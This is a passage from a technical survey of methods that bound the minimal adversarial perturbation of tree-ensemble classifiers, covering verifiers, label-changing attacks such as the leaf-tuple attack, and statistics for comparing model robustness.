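4. Treat each group as a single tree whose leaves are these boxes, and compute the independent-tree bound.
5. If the bound is not negative, merge the groups in the same way and try again.

With 100 trees merged in pairs, the first level leaves 50 groups, the second 25 and the third 13. The seventh leaves a single group, whose highest value is exactly M(ε). Every level gives a valid bound at least as tight as the one before, so we can stop at any of them. The number of leaf combinations limits how far we can go. If each tree has 32 leaves, a group of two trees has up to 1,024 combinations, a group of four about a million and a group of eight about a trillion. Most of these are out of reach or do not overlap, but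 the number that remain still grows quickly.

For the three stumps in l_1, merging the first two gives four boxes. The box where both output +1 requires x1 and x2 to be above 0.3, so it is 0.6 away. At radii between 0.3 and 0.5, the merged pair can therefore contribute at most 0 and the third stump contributes −1, so the total is at most −1. Just beyond 0.5, the third stump can output +1 and the total can become positive, so merging proves a lower bound of 0.5, which equals ε*.

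The lower bound depends on which trees are grouped. Merging the first and third stumps, or the second and third, still gives a lower bound of only 0.3, because the conflict that prevents the label from changing is between the first two. The published algorithm groups consecutive trees and does not search for the groups that give the best bound.

Chen and colleagues also have a refinement that takes some account of overlaps between groups. It goes through the groups in order and computes, for each box i,

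d_i = v_i + max { d_j : box j is in the previous group and overlaps box i }

The highest d in the last group is an upper bound on M(ε). It rules out conflicts between neighbouring groups but not between groups further apart. On the ijcnn1 dataset, this raised the average proved radius from 0.026 to 0.027 and took half the time, because it needed less merging. On HIGGS, it raised the radius from 0.0022 to 0.0023 but took 17 times as long.

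Chen and colleagues turn these tests into a lower bound on ε* by running a ten-step binary search and keeping the largest radius that passed. If the search starts with the range from 0 to 1, ten steps narrow it only to about 0.001, which is too coarse for their webspam model, whose average ε* is 0.00076.

With more than two classes, we run the search once for each other class, as in exact solving, and keep the smallest radius. Devos, Cascioli and Davis warn in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that naively reducing a multi-class problem to two-class ones can give incorrect results. For example, when we ask for a particular new label B, B may outscore the original class while a third class, C, outscores both. Even then, the smallest radius over all the other classes is a valid lower bound on ε*.

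The l_∞ version accepts any box as the set of permitted changes, so the limit can differ by feature or by direction. Chen and colleagues use this to test pixels one at a time in images of handwritten digits, and find many that can take any value without changing the prediction.

### Why other norms need a distance check

The method relies on the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, they all share a point. In l_∞, the inputs within distance ε also form a box, so the pairwise test can include it. If all the leaf boxes overlap each other and each contains a point within distance ε, some input within distance ε lies in all of them.

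The argument fails when the inputs within distance ε don't form a box, as in l_1, where they form a diamond, and l_2, where they form a ball. For the three stumps with an l_1 radius of 0.4, the leaves for x1 above 0.3 and x2 above 0.3 are each within reach. Their boxes overlap, but every point in the overlap is at least 0.6 away.

Wang and colleagues fix this by adding a step. Whenever the algorithm merges leaves, it uses the point-to-box formula to compute the distance from the input to the shared box, and discards the box if it is too far away.

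Without the check, every proved radius would still be valid, because the extra boxes could only raise the estimate of M(ε). But the bound would be looser, and merging the first two stumps would prove 0.3 instead of 0.5. Similarly, a tool that handles only l_∞ still gives valid lower bounds in l_1 and l_2, because the l_∞ distance is never larger than the other two.

Wang and colleagues tested the extended method in l_1 on robustly trained ensembles of 20 trees. They merged groups of three trees over two levels, which left three groups. The verified error matched the exact MILP's on four of five datasets, and on the fifth it was 8.8%, compared with 8.6% for the MILP. The method was only 2 to 8 times faster, because the MILP took less than a tenth of a second per input on models this small.

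### How close the bounds come to ε*

The advantage is much greater on larger models. Chen and colleagues compared their method with the exact MILP and its linear relaxation on nine datasets, using boosted models with 4 to 1,000 trees. The table shows average l_∞ distances for models with ordinary training, with features scaled to [0, 1]. The speedup is for the multi-level method relative to the MILP and includes the time for all steps of the binary search.

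| Dataset | Exact ε* | Linear relaxation | Multi-level bound | Bound as share of ε* | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 100% | 71 |
| breast-cancer | 0.210 | 0.064 | 0.208 | 99% | 12 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.030 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 87% | 46 |
| diabetes | 0.049 | 0.015 | 0.042 | 86% | 3.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 86% | 97 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 0.057 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 81% | 39 |
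| covtype | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 79% | 105 |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.00035 | 0.0022 | 79% | 3,163 |
| webspam | 0.00076 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 66% | 117 |

(The published speedup for ijcnn1 is 4.6, but the published times, 4.64 and 0.101 seconds, give 46.)

There is little reason to use the linear relaxation on its own as a lower bound. It reaches only 13% to 31% of ε*, while the multi-level bound reaches 66% to 100%. It is also not much faster than the exact MILP. On HIGGS, the relaxation took 50 minutes per input, the MILP took 68 minutes, and the multi-level method took 1.3 seconds.

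The shares are less precise than they look. On covtype, Fashion-MNIST, HIGGS and MNIST, the exact averages come from 50 inputs, while the multi-level averages appear to come from 500. The 100% on MNIST is a ratio of two numbers that both round to 0.011. And since these are averages, the bound for a single input may be much looser than average.

For robustly trained models, the multi-level bound is 70% to 100% of ε*. On a robust MNIST model with 200 trees, it proved that at least 78% of the test images are classified correctly under every l_∞ change of size up to 0.2. Computing the bound took 12.6 seconds per image, compared with about ten minutes for the MILP.

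A loose bound can rank two models in the wrong order. On HIGGS, the average ε* is 0.0084 for the robust model and 0.0028 for the ordinary one. The linear relaxation gives 0.00031 and 0.00035, which makes the robust model look slightly less robust than the ordinary one. The multi-level bound gives 0.0063 and 0.0022, which is the correct order.

### Searching the most promising leaves first

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) point out in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* that most of the work in merging goes into combinations that do not affect the bound. Each level also takes far more computation than the last, so the method tends to stall after a few levels. It produces a label-changing input only if it finishes merging all the trees.

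Veritas builds leaf tuples one tree at a time. For each partial tuple, it adds up the values of the leaves chosen so far. For every remaining tree, it then adds the highest value among the leaves that overlap the region the chosen leaves share. This estimate is at least as high as the total of any complete tuple that extends the partial one. Veritas always extends the partial tuple with the highest estimate, and the highest estimate on its list is always an upper bound on M(ε). Before Veritas chooses any leaf, this upper bound is the independent-tree bound.

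For the three stumps with an l_1 radius of 0.4, the starting estimate is +1. (Veritas accepts an l_1 limit as a search constraint, although the published robustness tests use l_∞.) In the first stump, choosing x1 at most 0.3 gives an estimate of −1 and choosing x1 above 0.3 gives +1, so the search extends the second choice. Adding the leaf for x2 above 0.3 would put the input 0.6 away, which is over the limit, so Veritas rejects that leaf. The other leaf gives an estimate of −1. Both remaining estimates are negative, which proves that the label is safe at 0.4 before the search completes any tuple.

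Veritas can also search for label changes. It multiplies the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor below 1, which favours tuples that are nearly complete. A complete tuple with a positive score gives a label-changing input, and so an upper bound on ε*. The factor then rises gradually towards 1. If Veritas runs out of time, it still returns its current upper bound on the score and the best complete tuple found so far.

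Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with the merging method on a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 binary searches with a limit of ten seconds per step. Each search looked for the smallest l_∞ change that turns a digit into a specified other digit. Veritas proved a larger radius in 15.5% of the searches and the same radius in the rest. In 99% of them, it proved that its answer was optimal by finding a label change at the next possible whole-number pixel difference. In 59% of the steps, it reached the merging method's best bound more than 1,000 times faster.

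These results strongly favour Veritas, but searching around a single input is fairly easy because nearby inputs can't reach most of the leaves. Devos and colleagues also placed random limits, some very loose, on the features of four other datasets. There, Veritas found the exact maximum score three to five times as often as merging did, and returned only bounds in the remaining cases.

### Splitting the input region

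Another approach keeps a list of input regions and splits those it cannot decide. It comes from abstract interpretation, which analyses computer programs by replacing exact values with simpler sets that contain them. For tree ensembles, these sets are usually boxes and intervals.

*Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2020) presents SILVA, which starts from the box of all inputs within l_∞ distance ε. SILVA bounds each class's total score by adding up the lowest and highest scores that each tree can give that class in the box. For example, if the original class scores at least 5 everywhere in the box and another class scores at most 4, the other class cannot win. If no other class can win, the label is safe throughout the box. If the original class cannot win, every point in the box is a counterexample. Otherwise, SILVA splits the box along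 the leaves of one tree and repeats the test on each piece. Because tree splits cut boxes into smaller boxes without rounding, the process ends with an exact answer once it has used every tree.

SILVA returns "stable" or "unstable" for the chosen ε. If the answer is "unstable", it also returns a box of inputs with a different label. If it runs out of time, the input stays undecided, so the share of stable inputs in a test set is known only as a range. In one test, SILVA had up to one second per image to check a random forest of 50 trees with depth up to 25. It found that between 41.6% and 44.6% of MNIST test images keep their label when every pixel may change by one brightness level out of 255.

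In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani extended VoTE to work in much the same way. It tests each region, returns "pass", "fail" or "unsure", and splits only the "unsure" regions. On a vehicle collision dataset, the extension cut verification time for a forest of 25 trees with depth 15 from 1,637 seconds to 2 seconds. On MNIST, where all 784 pixels can change, verifying the whole test set took 12 seconds for a forest of 25 trees with depth 10 and over two hours for one of 50 trees. With 75 trees, verification did not finish.

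A few inputs can account for much of the running time. In one of the slow VoTE runs, a single image took 34% of the time. On a boosted model for electric motor data, SILVA decided more than 99% of 10,000 inputs within 30 seconds each, but the hardest took 14 minutes. A time limit per input therefore saves a lot of time and leaves few inputs undecided. The undecided inputs should be reported separately because they are not a random sample.

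In Ranzato and Zanella's comparison, SILVA was 1.7 times faster than VoTE on the largest forest that VoTE finished and 6.6 times faster on the largest boosted model. However, they ran the two tools on separately trained models, and the robustness figures differed by up to 3.6 percentage points, a gap they could not explain. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) therefore compared the tools on identical models in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, converting the models from SILVA's format and back to check for errors. They also show that VoTE's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees, whereas the merging method has to store all its combinations and can run out of memory.

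Each run of SILVA or VoTE checks robustness at one radius, so finding a lower bound on ε* takes a binary search over radii. The search must treat an undecided result as a failure to prove robustness at that radius.

### Verifiers since 2025

Exact solving is still used when models are small enough. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* verifies its models with the 2016 MILP and the open-source solver SCIP. Solving time rose steeply with both the depth and the number of trees. Choosing the test radius was 10 to more than 1,000 times faster on a forest with a tenth of the trees. This is useful for planning an experiment, but a radius that is safe for the small forest may not be safe for the large one.

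*Counterfactual Maps* (2026) does much of the work in a preparation step. It lists the boxes of the whole ensemble once and arranges them in a search tree that groups neighbouring boxes. For each input, the distance to the region that encloses a branch is a lower bound on the distance to every box inside it. The search opens the closest branch first and stops when no unopened branch can contain a closer box than the best one found. If we stop it early, the smaller of the best distance found and the smallest remaining bound is a lower bound on the minimal distance. This method suits a model that has to answer many queries, but a large ensemble may have too many boxes to list.

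Other recent methods measure something different from ε*. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts the input regions that are sensitive to small changes in a chosen set of features. This count describes the whole model and gives no safe radius for a particular input. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) certifies a radius, but for a linear model built from the forest's paths, not the forest itself. It also measures distance by the paths that inputs take through the trees, so its radius is not a lower bound on ε* in any l_p norm.

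## Finding an upper bound by attacking the ensemble

A proved lower bound does not determine how far ε* lies above it. Attacks give an upper bound by finding perturbations that change the label. The fastest attacks take well under a second per input on ensembles that take an exact solver minutes or hours. However, an attack that stops too early returns too large a distance, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

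### Why gradient attacks fail

Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the output most, but the gradient is zero inside a tree ensemble's boxes. Estimating the gradient from the model's outputs does not help. ZOO, one such attack, changes one feature slightly and measures how much the model's loss changes. In the three-stump example, raising x1 from 0 to 0.001 leaves the sum at −3, as does raising x2 slightly, so ZOO has no gradient to follow and moves in an almost random direction.

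Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested this on an XGBoost model that detects phishing links. They averaged the model's accuracy under attack over l_∞ radii from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. The average was 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as the accuracy without an attack (0.981), and 0.362 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. ZOO was the weaker attack even though it used 980 queries per input and radius, compared with 150 for Square Attack. In a separate test, raising the number of ZOO steps from 20 to 200 made no difference.

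Another option is to smooth the trees so that they have a useful gradient. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, replace each split with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises gradually from 0 to 1. An input then goes partly left and partly right, and the share that goes to the side above the threshold η is

1 / (1 + exp(−(x_j − η) / (τσ_j)))

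where σ_j is the standard deviation of feature j and τ, the temperature, sets how gradual the change is. The attack follows the gradient of the smoothed model and then tests the result on the real one.

The temperature is hard to choose. For the three stumps at (0, 0), with σ_j = 1, the slope of the smoothed sum along x1 is only about 2 × 10^−11 at a temperature of 0.01, which is too small for the attack to follow. At 0.1 the slope is about 1, but the smoothed sum at (0.49, 0.29) is +0.64 although the real sum is −1, so the attack could return a point that does not change the label. The best temperature ranged from 0.026 to 0.105 across the three datasets that Castiglione and colleagues tested.

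Even a smoothed ensemble has nearly flat areas where the search gets stuck. Castiglione and colleagues add random noise to one feature at a time to escape them. On German credit data, with each feature allowed to move at most 20 percentile points, this lowered an XGBoost model's accuracy under attack from 42% to 36%. A genetic algorithm lowered it to 25%, so the smoothed attack can miss many label changes. The genetic algorithm took 90 seconds, and the smoothed attack took a third of a second.

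### Attacks that only query the model

SignOPT and HSJA (short for HopSkipJumpAttack) need only the predicted label. Both start from an input with another label and find the decision boundary by binary search along the line between that input and the original. SignOPT then looks for a direction from the original input in which the boundary is closer. HSJA uses the labels of random points near the boundary to estimate the direction perpendicular to it, then steps in that direction. These methods suit smooth boundaries, but the boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat pieces that meet at corners.

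In the three-stump example, suppose an l_2 attack has reached the boundary at (0.5, 0). The nearest label change is at (0.3, 0.3). To get there along the boundary, the attack must first move up to the corner at (0.5, 0.3), which increases the distance from 0.5 to 0.583. The distance then falls to 0.424 at (0.3, 0.3). An attack that accepts only shorter perturbations stays at 0.5. Under l_∞, the distance remains 0.5 all the way up to the corner, so changes in distance can't guide the attack there.

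*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent label-only attack for tabular data. The attack makes random changes of increasing size until the label changes, bisects back to the boundary, and then moves one feature at a time towards its original value as long as the new label holds. On five datasets, it changed the label to a chosen class for 96% to 100% of inputs to XGBoost, CatBoost and random forest models.

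These success rates are weak evidence about ε*, because almost any input can change class if the attack can move it far enough, and Kazoom and colleagues do not report the distances. Their attack also weights each feature by its influence on the model's prediction, measured by SHAP values, a common way to explain predictions. The weights therefore differ between models, so the distances would not be directly comparable even if they were reported.

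The Cube attack, by Andriushchenko and Hein, uses the model's score as well as its label. At a chosen l_∞ radius ε, it picks a few features at random, moves each up or down by the full ε, and keeps the change if the score moves towards the other label. With a radius of 0.4 on the three stumps, raising x1 changes the score from −3 to −1, and raising x2 as well changes it to +1.

This works because each stump depends on only one feature, so changing that feature alone can change the stump's output. A deeper tree may change its output only if two features move together, and then Cube has to pick both in the same step. Moving features by the full radius can also take them past an interval that would have helped the attack. Each run tests only one radius, so measuring a distance requires runs at several radii.

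### Searches that use the trees

An attacker with access to the trees can search over thresholds and leaves directly. The approximate attack of Kantchelian and colleagues does this for l_0. At each step, it changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and stops when the label flips.

Finding the best single-feature change by brute force would mean running the whole ensemble once for every threshold. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid this with a method they call symbolic prediction, which goes down each tree once and tracks the feature changes needed to reach each leaf. It skips any branch that can be reached only by changing two or more features. For each remaining leaf that requires a change, it records the feature, the interval the feature must enter and the effect on the score. Sorting these records over all trees gives the best change. For an ensemble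 with N nodes, this takes O(N log N) time, while brute force takes time proportional to N times the number of trees times a logarithmic factor. The method is fast enough that they generated more than 11 million adversarial examples while training one model.

This greedy search amounts to the exact l_0 method described earlier when the trees are stumps, but it gives only an upper bound for deeper trees. If a large change in score requires changing both x1 and x2, neither feature looks useful on its own, and the search may change several others instead.

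RBA-Appr, which Yang and colleagues published in 2019, finds the box of the ensemble that contains each training point with another label, and returns the point in those boxes closest to the input. If the only positive training point for the three stumps is (0.9, 0.8), RBA-Appr returns (0.5, 0.3), at an l_∞ distance of 0.5, while the minimal distance is 0.3. With few features this can work well. On breast-cancer, it found an average distance of 0.247, compared with an exact average of 0.222, and took less than a millisecond per input. With hundreds of features, most boxes contain no training point, so RBA-Appr can't find them.

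### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, search over leaf tuples instead of points. Starting from any input with another label, their attack repeats the following steps:

1. Find the box that the input's leaves share, and move to the point of that box nearest the original input.
2. Find the trees whose leaf boxes have an edge at this point. A shorter perturbation has to cross one of these edges, so the other trees can be ignored.
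3. For each of these trees, list the other leaves that overlap the box shared by the remaining K − 1 trees. Each one gives a valid tuple that differs from the current one in a single leaf.
4. Among the tuples that still give another label, choose the one nearest the original input. If it is closer than the current tuple, move there. Otherwise stop.

Changing one leaf can move several features at once, which lets the attack get past some of the corners where SignOPT and HSJA get stuck. Computing the new score also takes little computation, because it is the old score minus the old leaf's value plus the new leaf's value.

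The table shows the search on the three stumps in l_∞, without random restarts.

| Start | Nearest point in the current box | Distance | Possible changes of one leaf | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | Third stump to −1: the sum becomes −1, so the label reverts | Stops at 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 | Second stump to −1: distance 0.5. Third stump to −1: distance 0.3 | Moves to 0.3 |
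| | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | First or second stump to −1: the label reverts | Stops at 0.3, the true ε* |

The first search fails because reaching (0.3, 0.3) requires changing two leaves at once. Switching only the second stump to +1 leaves the distance at 0.5, and switching only the third to −1 restores the original label.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the final tuple is also better than some tuples beyond its immediate neighbours. Their guarantee covers all single-leaf changes that would shorten the distance, whether or not they keep the new label. No valid combination of these changes gives a shorter perturbation that still changes the label. If one did, the change in it that lowers the score least would keep the new label by itself, and the search would not have stopped. In the failed search above, switching the second stump does not shorten the distance, so the guarantee does not cover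 the combination that leads to 0.3.

The published attack uses 20 random starting points and keeps the best result. When a search gets stuck, the attack makes up to 300 random changes to try to restart it. On the standard MNIST model, these changes reduced the average l_2 distance from 0.108 to 0.072, compared with an exact minimum of 0.043. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other sets of moves without the random changes. Moving one feature at a time gave an average distance of 0.229. Moving to any leaf of any tree, and letting the other trees change as necessary, gave 0.081 but took 23 times as long as the leaf-tuple attack.

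### How far the attacks are from ε*

The following results are for a standard boosted model on MNIST with ten classes and 200 trees per class. Distances are l_∞ averages.

| Method | Distance | Multiple of exact ε* | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MILP | 0.014 | 1 | 375 s |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 0.029 | 2.07 | 0.24 s |
| Cube | 0.056 | 4 | 4.4 s |
| HSJA | 0.117 | 8.36 | 1.8 to 29 s |
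| SignOPT | 0.195 | 13.93 | 3.7 s |
| RBA-Appr | 0.983 | 70 | 4.1 s |

The attack averages cover 500 inputs, but the exact average covers only 50, so the multiples are approximate. Hongge Chen and colleagues, who trained these models, reported an exact average of 0.011, which would raise the leaf-tuple attack's multiple from 2.07 to 2.6. SignOPT and HSJA each had one starting point in the comparison, while Cube and the leaf-tuple attack had 20.

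MNIST is one of the harder cases. On the nine standard boosted models, the leaf-tuple attack's average l_∞ distance was between 1.00 and 2.15 times the exact one. On the ten robustly trained models, it was between 1.01 and 1.43 times the exact distance, and on random forests it was at most 1.17 times. The attack usually stops at a leaf tuple that differs from the optimal one in many trees. On HIGGS, with 300 trees, half of its results differed from the exact solution in at least 23 trees, although the average distances were close.

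Cube is less reliable. On breast-cancer it found an average of 0.530, more than twice the exact distance and worse than both label-only attacks.

### How a weak attack distorts a comparison

An attack overestimates ε* by a factor that varies from model to model, so its upper bounds can rank models incorrectly. If the bound were always twice ε*, the ranking would still be correct. The table compares two boosted models that distinguish the digits 2 and 6, one with standard training and one with robust training.

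| Method | Standard model | Robust model | Robust divided by standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact MILP | 0.065 | 0.313 | 4.8 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 0.097 | 0.333 | 3.4 |
| Cube | 0.143 | 0.337 | 2.4 |
| HSJA | 0.277 | 0.470 | 1.7 |
| SignOPT | 0.480 | 0.588 | 1.2 |
| RBA-Appr | 0.963 | 0.671 | 0.7 |

Robust training increased the model's exact distance almost fivefold. SignOPT's estimate rose by about a fifth, and RBA-Appr's fell. The weaker attacks overestimate the distance more for the standard model than for the robust one, probably because the standard model's nearest points with a different label lie in small boxes that are hard to find.

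The decline under RBA-Appr may come from where the thresholds lie. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white. If the standard model's thresholds are close to those extremes, moving an input into a training image's box can require changing some pixel by almost its full range. Robust training favours thresholds nearer the middle, which would bring the same boxes closer. Zhang and colleagues do not test this explanation.

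The sample sizes in the table also differ. The standard model's figures all come from 500 inputs. For the robust model, the attacks ran on all 1,990 test images and the MILP on at most 1,000. This has little effect here, because on 500 inputs the robust model's exact average is 0.317 and its leaf-tuple average is 0.331.

On the ijcnn1 dataset, however, the result depends on which inputs are used. On 500 inputs, the exact average is 0.031 for the standard model and 0.036 for the robust model. On a larger sample, the robust model's average is 0.022, and comparing that with the standard model's 0.031 would suggest that robust training made the model worse. Two models should therefore be compared on the same inputs.

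With a lower bound as well as an upper bound, we can sometimes compare two models without an exact solver. On 500 inputs from the 2 vs. 6 dataset, the verifier and the leaf-tuple attack bound the standard model's average l_∞ distance between 0.053 and 0.097, and the robust model's between 0.311 and 0.331. The ranges do not overlap, so the robust model must have the larger average ε* on these inputs. When the ranges overlap, we need a stronger attack or a tighter lower bound to rank the models.

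### Checking the strength of an attack

Sometimes an attack fails because the model is robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a random forest and an XGBoost model still detected 99.8% and 99.3% of malicious network connections under SimBA at a radius of 0.5. SimBA changes one feature at a time and tries only the two ends of its permitted range, so it can miss values in between that would change the label. The study therefore added a search that uses the trees' split points. At a radius of 0.2, both models detected 99.7% of connections under this search, compared with 99.8% and 99.7% of the same connections under SimBA. Both searches could have missed an evasion, but the study's exact MILP confirmed that the models were robust to the permitted changes.

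Comparing an attack with random noise is a simpler check. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares an optimised l_∞ attack on network intrusion detectors with random changes of the same maximum size. For an XGBoost model on the N-BaIoT dataset, at a radius of 0.5, the attack succeeded on 64.7% of inputs and noise on 26.1%. The gap was widest at a radius of 0.1, where it reached 52 percentage points. If an attack does no better than noise, either the search is poor or the radius is so large that almost any change works. An attack that beats noise may still be far from the optimum, as SignOPT easily does so on many models but can still return a distance 14 times too large.

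These two studies found very different robustness on versions of the same intrusion dataset, CIC-IDS2017. In the second, the attack on XGBoost outperformed noise by up to 38.5 percentage points. The studies' results probably differ partly because the first restricts which changes are possible, while the second lets every feature change. Their models and feature scales may also differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

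### Attacking many inputs

Measuring a model's robustness takes hundreds or thousands of attacks, and most tools start each one from scratch. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that successful attacks on the same model tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and webspam, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 500 of 10,000 adversarial examples.

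One method counts how often earlier attacks changed each feature and lets later attacks change only those changed most often. It fixes the other features at the input's values and removes every branch the input can no longer reach. The smaller ensemble gives the same output as the full one wherever the fixed features keep their values, so any label change found on it also occurs in the full ensemble. If the search finds nothing, a perturbation that also changes fixed features may still change the label.

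The method first restricts the search to the 5% of features that changed most often. It tests this subset on 100 inputs and, if necessary, expands it to 10%, 20%, 30% and finally 40% of features. It stops expanding once the test shows, with 90% confidence, that the restricted search misses a label change on fewer than a quarter of inputs. In practice, the restricted search missed a label change on 7.5% of inputs on average.

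A mixed version runs the full search whenever the restricted one fails. Over ten datasets, three types of ensemble and two attack methods, the restricted search was on average 9 times as fast as the full search, and the mixed version was 4 times as fast. For 10,000 inputs to an XGBoost model on MNIST, the mixed version cut the MILP's running time from 24 minutes to under 5.

The mixed version is suitable for measuring robust accuracy, because it finds a label change within the radius whenever the full search would. It is less suitable for measuring ε*, because when the restricted search succeeds, the method does not check whether changing other features would give a smaller perturbation. The table shows average l_∞ distances for XGBoost models and for GROOT forests, which are random forests trained to be robust.

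| Dataset | XGBoost, exact | XGBoost, mixed | GROOT, exact | GROOT, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.277 | 0.298 |
| webspam | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.052 |
| vehicle | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.149 | 0.168 |
| covtype | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.124 | 0.139 |

On MNIST, the exact distance is about 46 times as large for the GROOT forest as for XGBoost, but the mixed search gives a factor of only 15. As with the weak attacks above, the error is larger for the less robust model. We could still get an exact answer by passing the restricted search's result to the MILP solver as a starting solution and letting it finish, but this would be slower than the restricted search alone.

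Cascioli and colleagues also compared the leaf-tuple attack with Veritas, the search over partial leaf tuples from the previous section. The two had the same success rate on XGBoost models, and Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster. However, Veritas searched for the most confident wrong prediction within a fixed radius, so the perturbations it found were often nearly as large as the radius. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.3, their average size was 0.289, while the exact minimal distance averaged 0.006. To measure ε* with Veritas, we have to repeat the search at different radii, and ten steps of binary search would remove much of its speed advantage.

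Failed searches can also bias an average downwards. For the GROOT forest on a road safety dataset, the restricted MILP search gave an average distance of 0.075, below the exact average of 0.092, even though no single result can be smaller than its input's ε*. This is probably because the average leaves out the inputs on which the search found nothing, and these tend to be the most robust. Reports of an attack's average distance therefore need to include the number of failed searches.

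## Turning distances into a score and comparing models

Computing ε* on a test set gives one distance per input for each model. One model is usually more robust than another on some inputs and less robust on others, so comparing them requires a summary statistic. Different statistics can rank the models differently.

### Means, quantiles and curves

Most papers on tree ensembles report the mean distance. The median is less affected than the mean by a few very robust inputs, and lower quantiles describe the least robust ones. If the 10% quantile is 0.01, a perturbation of size 0.01 or less can change the label of about a tenth of the inputs. Kantchelian and colleagues draw box plots, which show the median, the quartiles and the smallest and largest distances. For attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls the mean or median distance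 the most useful single number.

A curve keeps all the information in the list. Let S(t) be the share of inputs whose ε* is greater than t. To draw S for n inputs, we sort the distances, start at 1 and step down by 1/n at each distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) builds its curves this way, by counting the minimal perturbations smaller than each t. If misclassified inputs have a distance of 0, S(t) is the robust accuracy at t, and S(0) is the model's ordinary accuracy.

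The mean distance is the area under this curve. A single distance can be written as an integral over all radii t, in which each radius counts 1 if it is smaller than ε* and 0 otherwise:

ε* = ∫₀^∞ 1[ε* > t] dt

Averaging both sides over the inputs gives

mean of ε* = ∫₀^∞ S(t) dt

Suppose model A has distances of 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50 on four inputs, and model B has a distance of 0.08 on all four.

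| Summary | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.08 | A |
| Median | 0.02 | 0.08 | B |
| Share of inputs with ε* above 0.05 | 25% | 100% | B |
| Share of inputs with ε* above 0.10 | 25% | 0% | A |

A's curve is 1 up to 0.02 and 0.25 from there to 0.50, so its area is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.14. The one robust input contributes 0.125 of that. B's curve stays at 1 up to 0.08 and then drops to 0.

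The summaries give different rankings because the curves cross. If A's curve were never below B's, A would do at least as well on the mean, on every quantile and at every radius.

The curves of real models also cross. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed using curves in place of measurements at a single radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then compared four robust training methods for neural networks on the image dataset CIFAR-10. At an l_∞ radius of 1/255, the adversarially trained network had the lowest robust error (1 minus robust accuracy) of the four, 0.38, but at 8/255 it had the highest, 0.92. A network trained with a robust loss function moved from third place to first. Of 22 conference papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 gave results for only one radius.

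Testing at a single radius can also lead to overfitting, because a training method can push the decision boundary just past that radius and improve robustness little at larger radii. Two of the curves that Risse and colleagues plotted change slope at about the training radius, which may be a sign of this.

Scionis and colleagues found similar instability in rankings based on AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks on neural networks. When they varied the l_2 radius on CIFAR-10, 17 defended models moved at least five places. They propose a ranking that does not depend on a chosen radius. At each radius, they take the highest robust accuracy among the compared models, and call the resulting curve the defense frontier. Their Defense Optimality Index scores each model by its gap to the frontier over the whole range of radii.

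Using an area to combine all radii is still a choice, because it gives each radius equal weight. In the example, the area under the frontier is 0.185, which leaves a gap of 0.045 for A and 0.105 for B. Plain area gaps always rank models in the same order as the mean distance, since we subtract every model's area from the same total.

If changes larger than some size c do not matter, we can compute the area only up to c. This is the same as replacing every distance above c with c before averaging. B has the larger mean for any c between 0.02 and 0.26, and A has the larger mean for any c above 0.26.

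### Misclassified inputs

An input that the model already gets wrong needs no attack. There are three common ways to treat it:

- **Leave it out.** The mean then describes only the inputs that the model classifies correctly.
- **Count its distance as zero.** Scionis and colleagues and Risse and colleagues do this by defining an adversarial example as an input that does not get its true label, so a misclassified input needs a change of size 0.
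- **Measure from the predicted label.** Zhang and colleagues define the distance this way. It measures how stable the prediction is, whether or not it is right, and it works for inputs without known labels.

Suppose model C classifies eight of ten inputs correctly, each with an ε* of 0.10. It misclassifies the other two, and the smallest perturbation that changes either wrong label has size 0.05. Model D classifies all ten correctly, each with an ε* of 0.085.

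| Treatment of misclassified inputs | Mean for C | Mean for D |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 0.100 | 0.085 |
| Count as zero | 0.080 | 0.085 |
| Measure from the predicted label | 0.090 | 0.085 |

D is more robust than C only if errors count as zero. The mean distance is then the accuracy multiplied by the mean over correctly classified inputs, which for C is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. Both factors are worth reporting, because the product alone does not show whether a model is inaccurate or fragile.

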